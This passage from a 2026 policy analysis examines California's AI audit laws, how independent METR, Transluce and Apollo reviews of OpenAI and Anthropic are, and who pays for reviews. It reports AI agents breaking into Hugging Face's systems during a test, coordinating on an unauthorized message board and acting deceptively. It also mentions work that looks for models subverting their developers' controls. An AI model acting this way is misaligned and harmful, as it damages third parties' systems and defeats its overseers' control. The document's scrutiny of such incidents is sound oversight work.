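Having someone other than the developer pay the reviewer looks easier to copy. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement, with government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Neither California law creates such a pool. SB 813 also gives the agency no power to assign reviewers, although some other laws let the state choose them.

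The agency could more easily adopt the repeat checks, by designating an IVO only if it lets a second team redo a small random sample of its tests. The trial offers tentative evidence that such checks help even where clients still choose and pay the auditor. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after the researchers had recently rechecked one of their plants. But in California the developer would have to give the second team access to its model, and someone would have to pay for the extra work.

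## How independent have privately arranged AI reviews been so far?

No one has yet reviewed a developer under either California law, but AI companies have let outsiders examine their models by private agreement. In the best-documented cases, the reviewers took no fee but still needed the company to grant them access, let them use its AI models and approve any confidential details they wanted to publish.

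### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity test. The Decoder reported that METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents after OpenAI disclosed the attack. METR published that proposal on July 28 and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, so the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. METR published the result, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26.

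Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. The extra visits gave them much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search.

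METR ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. METR estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too.

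The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. METR had proposed close versions of six of them in its July post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behavior. METR had also wanted such investigations to cover how training had produced the behavior and whether it was part of a broader pattern, but the agreement left out both questions. It also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

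Six days would hardly have been enough for all that, and nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything. But the example shows how a developer can limit a review's scope without changing its conclusions. A customer or regulator would probably most want answers to the excluded questions about safeguards and fixes.

### Free credits and a borrowed model

Following its standard policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the team had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the record. This is the arrangement that The Next Web criticized.

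Money was probably the least important part of this dependence. METR reported on its website in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could have paid the $400,000 itself. A smaller reviewer might not have been able to.

Other help was harder to replace. OpenAI raised the limit on METR's use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also provided GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters that had hindered the analysis, and METR called this access crucial. Using another company's model would probably have meant giving OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

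The borrowed model left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Its output also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it summarized an agent's malicious and deceptive act without conveying the malice or the deception. METR worried that its report might therefore describe the agents too charitably.

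METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but was not confident it would have noticed. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, so they often had to trust it. None of this shows that OpenAI interfered. A rival's model might have made similar mistakes, though it would not have been judging copies of itself.

### How OpenAI could influence the report

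OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. According to METR, OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR responded by making corrections and changing the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, METR said its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies." The investigators knew that a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this concern affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

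That footnote is the most direct evidence available of how dependence works in AI reviews. METR had no fee to lose, but it felt a pressure similar to that on an audit firm that wants next year's contract, because it was protecting its own and other investigators' access. That motive is respectable, but it could still soften a report, and a rule about payment would not address it. METR disclosed the pressure, so readers could take it into account when judging the report's tone.

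### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators who work inside a company this way are called embedded assessors.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But embedded evaluators have to depend on the company operationally to some extent. The six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

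Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic had more control over an earlier METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. An older agreement let Anthropic block that review entirely or redact any part of it, but Anthropic did neither. The earlier review was also much narrower, because the three reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report.

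Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on terms that give them less access and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge on September 12. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, which its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as "not comparable" to an employee's.

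Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them. OpenAI also has a say in who reviews it, because it must approve each person Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are ordinary reasons for screening.

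Apollo Research's team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic and will stay for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

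Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyze the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A firm that a developer might buy has a reason to please that developer, although Goodfire's refusal of that much money is some evidence of its independence.

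The METR and Transluce arrangements are the easiest to compare:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Payment | None for the assessment published in November | None |
| Help from the company | Equipment, workspace, free tokens | Computing power, devices, workspace |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
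| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

The most restrictive of these terms bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, it could not include that finding in its public report. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's management but part of the organization's governance.

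Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test, but there is no written record and OpenAI won't confirm the remark, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

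OpenAI can also request a delay before an assessor publishes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked for this in September, when its principles for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but a long one could let a company sell a model for months before its customers heard about a problem.

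OpenAI's protocols may be stricter than California's rules in one respect. They provide for cooling-off periods, which usually require a reviewer to wait before taking a job with the company. California legislators dropped a year-long wait of that kind from AB 1405.

### METR's findings about Anthropic

METR had been working at Anthropic for two months before the October announcement. From August 12 to October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data such as benchmark scores, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR again took free tokens but no payment.

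METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. An analysis based on one index of model ability gave 1.9 times, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

METR also compared these findings with Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In that version, Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

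Anthropic's public wording was literally true but understated the acceleration. This mattered because the company had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

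METR needed access to private documents to make this comparison. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but it let METR publish the finding.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main estimate. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

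Anthropic's reason is believable, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to competitors. But the company under review decided on the redactions, and readers cannot judge whether each one was necessary. The redactions matter more because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate, but for now the public has to trust METR's judgment.

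In an earlier exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company similarly approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Is METR independent enough?

In a September essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not independent enough, since it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a research center that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to step aside if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have dated or lived with the people they audit.

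The point that developers can revoke reviewers' access is hard to answer. It also weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors for writing a report it dislikes. The social ties are a fair concern too, and AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rule is broad enough to cover a close friendship or a romance.

METR's published work gives some reason to trust it anyway. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the analysis and said the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still let METR do a much deeper assessment three months later and gave up its veto in October, which suggests that companies do not simply drop harsh reviewers.

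Still, this is one reviewer and one company, at a time when Anthropic wanted to show that it was open to scrutiny. METR can also be blunt more easily than most reviewers, because it has donors and other companies want to work with it. Companies may have refused other reviews, ended them early or blocked their publication, and those cases would leave little public record.

Even a fully independent embedded assessor can only report its findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if companies give them little weight in their decisions.

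### Why reviews under the California laws may differ

METR and Transluce took no fee, so their work cannot show how a fee affects a reviewer's judgment. Under the California laws, commercial firms may charge for reviews and depend on the income. They would still want to be hired again, even with SB 813's ban on contingent payment. These firms will probably face more financial pressure than METR has.

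These reviewers also did a different job from a compliance auditor's. METR was trying to learn why agents had misbehaved and how fast a company's research was moving. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such risks, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, was writing in a personal capacity. An auditor who checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised has a clearer standard, and a lenient report would be easier to expose.

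Like METR, an IVO that tests for dangerous behavior would need the developer's cooperation. If the agency read SB 813's criterion on operational dependence strictly, it could exclude any team that works in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, which would rule out the closest kind of inspection. The agency could instead allow this arrangement and require IVOs to disclose it, along with any requests for access that the developer refused. Transluce has already promised to publish what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI declined.

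## What would the public learn from a review?

Under the two California laws, the public will be able to find out who audits AI systems and roughly how auditors and IVOs work. It may never learn what they find, because neither law requires anyone to publish the findings. SB 53 makes large developers publish some safety information, and people could sometimes get a report held by a state agency through a public records request, but both sources leave large gaps.

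### One audit from contract to archive

Suppose that in 2030 a large developer hires a registered auditor to check whether it has followed its SB 53 framework. Nobody has to send the agency a copy of the contract or tell it that an audit is under way. The contract can also restrict what the auditor says later. According to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Venture Capital Fund Performance* (2013), two private parties "can generally contract for confidentiality". AB 1405 does not stop a developer from demanding such a term.

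The auditor reads the developer's records, interviews its staff and writes a report. Under the text on CalMatters, the report must cover whether the developer followed its internal safety standards and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. It might say, for example, that the developer ran nine of the twelve safety tests it had promised and could not produce logs for the other three. Outsiders would want to know this, but the auditor has to give the report only to the developer.

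The agency normally sees none of this. If it investigates a complaint about the auditor, it may obtain the information it reasonably needs. That would probably include the audit report if the complaint alleged that the auditor hid a finding. AB 1405 gives the Legislature no right to see the report.

A court could see more. Someone suing over harm could ask the judge to order the developer to hand over the audit, though the judge might keep trade secrets out of the public file. To use the audit in its defense, the developer would almost certainly have to let the other side examine it. The public might therefore first hear about a finding years later, in a lawsuit.

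The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. The public has no right to see them, but they should still exist if someone later files a complaint or lawsuit.

An IVO's risk assessment that isn't also a covered audit could leave less of a record. SB 813 does not specify what the findings must contain, who must receive them or how long the IVO must keep them. The agency could set a retention period, since poor record-keeping is one of the grounds it must consider for ending a designation.

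### What the state will publish or receive

The agency must publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs on its website, with a notice that they are not an endorsement of any AI system. It must also report its working groups' findings to the Legislature. SB 813 does not require the agency to publish a list of the IVOs it designates, though the agency would have little reason to keep their names secret.

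AB 1405's registry will show the public who the auditors are and which standards they claim to follow. Auditors must update their entries within 90 days of any change that makes the published information materially wrong or incomplete. CIO Dive listed transparency among the registry's standards, but that transparency covers the auditors, not the AI systems they audit.

The registry will also be less informative than legislators first planned. The 2025 draft on AGORA required an auditor to describe its methods in enough detail for a third party to judge whether its audits met industry standards. The enacted law only requires an auditor to refer to the standards it applies and describe the basis for any claims it makes about accuracy, reliability or validity. An auditor could comply by citing a few well-known standards, and readers could not tell how carefully it applied them.

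Each IVO's annual report must cover its methods and funding, changes to its governance policies that affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. The IVO does not have to list its clients, although a large new client might count as a relevant change in funding. It also doesn't have to report which models it tested or whether a developer ended a review early.

| Document | Who must receive it | Can the public see it? |
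|---|---|---|
| Criteria for IVOs | Published online | Yes |
| Auditor's registry entry | The agency, which publishes it | Yes, except for redacted trade secrets |
| IVO's annual report | The agency and the Legislature | No duty to publish, but probably available on request with redactions |
| Auditor's report on a developer | The developer | Only if the developer or auditor releases it, or a court or agency does |
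| Misconduct report about an auditor | The agency | No duty to publish, and possibly exempt from public records requests |
| Large developer's SB 53 transparency report | Published online | Yes, with redactions |

### Redactions

An IVO may redact its annual report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In any published version, it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. For example, it might say that it removed some test questions because developers could train their models on the answers. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

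This wording closely follows SB 53, which allows a developer to redact documents when it publishes them. But according to the text on GovBuddy, SB 813 allows redactions when an IVO "provides documents" to comply with its reporting duty, so the agency and the Legislature may also receive a redacted report. SB 813 does not expressly give the agency a right to see the full version. Unless the agency requires that access as a condition of designation, the five-year rule may preserve information that officials cannot easily inspect.

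AB 1405's redaction rule is narrower but has fewer requirements. A registered auditor may make "reasonable redactions" to the operating procedure in its registry entry only to protect trade secrets, but it does not have to describe or justify them.

### The confidentiality clause that legislators removed

The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing a developer's confidential information without the developer's written permission, with several exceptions. The exceptions covered subpoenas, official inquiries by government regulators, lawsuits that the developer brought against the auditor, the sale or merger of an audit practice, professional consultation and peer review, and disclosures that another law specifically permitted. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the purpose was to protect the auditee's information.

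The marked-up text on CalMatters shows that legislators struck out the clause and kept only the whistleblower rules from the same section. AB 1405 does not replace the clause, and SB 813 has no equivalent. Critics who claim that these laws require reviews to stay secret are therefore relying on the old draft.

The deletion may change little in practice, because a developer can put the same restriction in its contract with the auditor. The contract could even be stricter than the draft, which allowed auditors to answer a regulator's questions. A contract cannot override a court order, and it probably couldn't stop the agency from obtaining information in an investigation. But an auditor that volunteered a worrying finding to a state official might risk a lawsuit from its client.

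SB 813 doesn't settle the matter for IVOs either. Its independence criterion covers freedom from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations" but does not mention publishing them. An IVO could therefore meet the criterion even if the developer could stop it from releasing a harsh assessment.

Licensed accountants still face a restriction similar to the old clause. Their professional rules generally forbid them to disclose a client's confidential information without consent, and AB 1405 leaves those rules in place.

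### What SB 53 makes large developers publish

SB 53 gives the public limited information about private reviews. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

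The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." If an IVO's tests were part of those assessments, their results should appear in the summary. But the developer writes the summary and does not have to name the evaluator or disclose whether the evaluator disagreed. A sentence stating that an outside firm had tested the model for biological risks might be enough to disclose the evaluator's involvement.

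Many reviews would not appear there. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving such things as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A review of whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants would fall outside that definition. If a review started after a model's release, the developer would not have to issue a new report until it released another model or substantially modified that one. A company that uses a model only internally sends confidential summaries of its risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services.

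SB 53 does give private findings some indirect force. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If an auditor tells a developer that it skipped three promised tests, and the developer then announces that it has followed its framework in full, the audit would make it very hard for the developer to claim good faith. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, but would first have to find out that the audit existed.

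Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that SB 53 needed a strong requirement for outside verification. The advocacy group quoted the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort what the public understands, as tobacco companies did. A confidential audit can alert a developer's managers to a false claim, but it solves only part of that problem because it gives the public no new reason to believe the developer's true claims.

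### Could a public records request reach the findings?

Anyone can request records from most California state agencies under the Public Records Act. The Act covers writings about public business that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained", according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 7920.530*. If an audit report stays with the developer and its auditor, no agency has prepared, owned, used or retained it, so the Act probably doesn't cover it.

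The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Regents v. Superior Ct* (2013) supports this reading. Reuters had asked the University of California for performance figures on venture capital funds it had invested in, run by Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia, but the two firms had stopped giving the university most of those figures. A trial judge ordered the university to make reasonable efforts to get them, and the appeal court set that order aside. The university conceded that the figures related to public business, but the court held that the firms' records were not public records because the university had not prepared, owned, used or retained them.

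If the agency obtains an audit report, perhaps while investigating a complaint, the public may be able to get it under the Public Records Act. SB 53 expressly exempts safety incident reports and assessments of internal use from that act. SB 813 and AB 1405 contain no such exemption, so the agency would need to find one elsewhere in California law to withhold the report.

The agency would have several exemptions to choose from. *California Public Records Act Primer* (Chadwick, Loy and colleagues, 2023) describes one for the investigative files of law enforcement and licensing agencies, which can apply even after an investigation ends. To use this exemption, the agency might argue that running a registry is a form of licensing. It could also withhold a record if the public interest in withholding it clearly outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

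Trade secrets may also be exempt from disclosure. Waymo, the self-driving car company, gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles information to get a permit. The resulting court case showed that companies can protect trade secrets after submitting them to an agency, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022).

If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest when it can reasonably separate the two. A requester might therefore receive an auditor's conclusions with the technical pages blacked out. That is the best realistic outcome, and it is possible only if the agency has obtained the report and no exemption covers the whole file.

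The IVOs' annual reports should be easier to get, because the agency will hold them and SB 813 does not exempt them from disclosure. The Public Records Act does not cover the Legislature's copies, but a separate open-records law does.

### Do the reasons for secrecy cover conclusions?

In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups asked California to impose a duty of confidentiality on auditors that would protect trade secrets, "shareholder interests and other business information". Almost any bad finding could hurt shareholders, so a duty that broad could cover nearly everything in a critical report. The same letter called for standards that would let the public evaluate and rely on auditors' reports, but the public would need to see the reports to do that.

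Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold technical detail, such as how a developer trains its models or filters dangerous requests, but they rarely justify withholding a review's conclusions. BB&K's *New Public Records Act Opinion Considers Extent of Trade Secret Privilege* notes that whether information counts as a trade secret can depend on whether the people who receive it could gain economically from it. A competitor would gain little from learning that a developer had run nine of its twelve promised tests, though the disclosure might embarrass the developer.

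Security is a better argument for secrecy, because even one sentence can help an attacker. If a reviewer announced that a model's biological weapons filter failed when users wrote in a particular language, people would try that language the same day. But the reviewer could leave out the language, or wait until the developer had fixed the flaw, and still tell the public that the safeguard had failed.

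The effect of publication on candor is harder to assess. Employees may speak less freely if they expect a public report to quote them, and a developer may share fewer documents. A reviewer can address much of this concern by publishing its conclusions without names, quotations or interview notes. METR's redacted reports on OpenAI and Anthropic show that a reviewer can publish serious criticism while leaving out much of the evidence. But even a public summary might make a developer more cautious, and would give it a reason to dispute the wording.

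The University of California's experience shows that this risk is real. In 2003, a court ruled that the university had not justified withholding the returns of its private equity funds. Kleiner Perkins then stopped sharing figures for individual funds and stopped inviting the university into new ones, and Sequoia did the same until 2010. In 2005, the Legislature responded with a compromise that protected details such as the companies each fund had invested in, but kept each fund's overall return and fees public. The university kept publishing the returns it had, but the compromise did not persuade Kleiner Perkins to resume sharing figures.

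If a rule required public summaries, a developer that expected a bad result could likewise skip the review. This is a serious objection to compulsory publication while reviews remain voluntary, but it would be much weaker if the state made reviews compulsory.

Voluntary publication has its own problem, because a developer can commission several reviews and release only the best one. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it. One review would wrongly clear the model 30% of the time. If the developer hires three reviewers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is

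*1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or about 66%.*

The developer could then publish a clean report that its author honestly believed, and the public would not know about the other two. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might apply if the developer was large and the flaw created a catastrophic risk, but someone would again have to learn about the hidden reviews to prove a violation.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the reviewers. In 2024, the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised AI evaluators to "show their work" where the field had not agreed on standards, so that they too could be evaluated. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this advice in its analysis of AB 1405. If audit reports stay private, people using the state's registry may struggle to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

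Earlier versions of two California measures, SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, and SB 503, a bill on bias in health care AI, would have required companies to publish high-level summaries of independent audits. Legislators removed those requirements. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill with a similar requirement for large frontier developers.

Anthropic proposed going further in its June 2026 policy framework, by having outside evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report. The reviews would cover any disagreement with the report's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information such as a model's architecture, but could generally publish anything else. The proposal shows that at least one leading developer thinks evaluators can publish their conclusions without exposing its secrets. But these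 reviews would be compulsory, so the proposal doesn't address the worry that developers would avoid voluntary ones.

The agency could probably take a smaller step without new legislation. As a condition of designation, it could require each IVO to disclose how many reviews it had completed for each developer, how many had ended early and how many the developer had allowed it to publish. These figures would show when a developer had allowed only some of its reviews to be published, without revealing anything about a model's design or weaknesses.

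## Would the cost of review fall harder on small developers?

If every developer had to buy the same review, small developers would spend a much larger share of their revenue on it. Reviews are optional under SB 813, so the burden on small developers depends largely on whether customers, insurers, public bodies or later laws begin to require them.

### The fixed-cost argument

Part of the work in a review is the same for any client. The reviewer has to learn how the system works, agree on a scope, set up tests and write a report. Someone at the developer has to find documents and answer questions, and a company with 30 employees may have nobody to spare.

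Suppose a review costs $400,000, the value of the computing credits METR used at OpenAI. The real price could be far lower or higher. At $400,000, a review would cost 2% of revenue for a developer with $20 million in sales and 0.002% for one with $20 billion, so the smaller company would spend 1,000 times as large a share of its revenue.

The calculation assumes that both developers pay the same price, which is unlikely because a large developer usually has more models, users and internal systems to check. The table keeps the small developer's cost at $400,000, or 2% of its revenue, and varies how fast the cost grows with developer size.

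| When revenue grows tenfold, the cost of a review | Cost to the $20 billion developer | Share of its revenue | The small developer's burden is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $400,000 | 0.002% | 1,000 times as heavy |
| Doubles | $3.2 million | 0.016% | 125 times as heavy |
| Grows fivefold | $50 million | 0.25% | 8 times as heavy |
| Grows tenfold | $400 million | 2% | The same |

Review would take the same share of revenue from small and large developers only if its cost grew as fast as revenue, and a $400 million review is hard to imagine. How the cost varies probably depends on the kind of review. The cost of a compliance audit should rise with the number of controls a company has. The cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities depends more on the model, so a small company with a very capable model might pay nearly as much as a large one.

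Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A startup with $20 million in sales and $300 million from investors could easily pay for the review, while one that relies on its sales alone might have to delay hiring two engineers.

### Small companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The closest precedent for an audit of a developer's controls is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Managers of public companies must assess the controls behind their financial reports, and many companies must also pay an outside auditor to check that assessment.

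The early costs fell harder on small companies. According to IAS Plus' *US GAO report on SOx impact on small public companies* (2006), companies worth $75 million or less that had implemented Section 404 paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, nearly nine times the $0.13 paid by companies worth more than $1 billion.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, returned to the subject in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Auditors rarely bill separately for checking controls, so GAO looked at the audit fees of 98 companies that outgrew an exemption from the outside check between 2019 and 2023. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year the companies lost the exemption. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, and some exempt companies pay for an early check to prepare. GAO cautioned that its sample does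 not represent all public companies.

The auditor's fee is only part of the cost. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. If AI reviews follow the same pattern, a developer's own staff time could cost nearly as much as the reviewer's fee.

In a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO also cited, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Costs rose far more slowly than revenue, which puts Sarbanes-Oxley near the top of the table and suggests that the rows there are the most realistic.

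Congress responded in 2010 by permanently exempting companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the outside check. In 2012 it let many newly public companies skip the check for up to five years. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed limiting the requirement to companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares for two years in a row, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimated that this would newly exempt 26.7% of the companies that report to it, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

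Several studies that GAO reviewed found signs that investors demanded a higher return from young exempt companies because the investors had less reliable information about them. Other studies found that exempt companies saved money and could spend more on research. A small AI developer that skips a review could likewise have more money for engineers but more trouble convincing cautious customers.

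The comparison is limited because the Sarbanes-Oxley check is compulsory, while a review in California is voluntary. A public company above the threshold has to pay for the check or leave the public markets.

### How an optional review could become necessary

The right to decline a review is less useful if nobody will do business with a developer that declines. Suppose a hospital group asks every AI supplier for an IVO's report. A large supplier can buy one review and show it to hundreds of customers, while a startup might have to spend $400,000 on a review to bid for a $300,000 contract.

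There is some evidence that business customers want AI audits, but it is weak evidence that small developers are losing sales. CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that many enterprises already have outside firms audit their AI systems voluntarily. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the publication that she expected an ecosystem with "more required or expected audits." However, a company that has its own systems audited may still buy from suppliers that have no review.

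Insurers could add to the pressure by charging unreviewed developers more or refusing to cover them. State departments could require developers to have a review before bidding for contracts. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires insurers or departments to do this, and both possibilities are more speculative than pressure from customers or new laws. A developer might also want a review in case someone sues it.

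Customers can give large suppliers an advantage without formally demanding anything. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricted how companies handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how it changed websites' choice of technology vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They tracked more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, visiting each as if from France and recording which vendors it used.

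One week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining most. The researchers found that the websites' choices drove the change, not how readily visitors gave consent. They suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because it offers a better product or seems less likely to cause legal trouble. An AI buyer worried about safety could likewise choose a famous developer with a well-known reviewer.

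Overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, but advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. The later figures are less reliable because websites had been adding vendors for years and the researchers had no clean comparison group. They also did not measure whether websites paid higher prices.

The GDPR was compulsory too, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. A California business that chooses an unreviewed AI developer breaks neither of the 2026 laws, so it has much less reason to drop small suppliers.

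### Later laws

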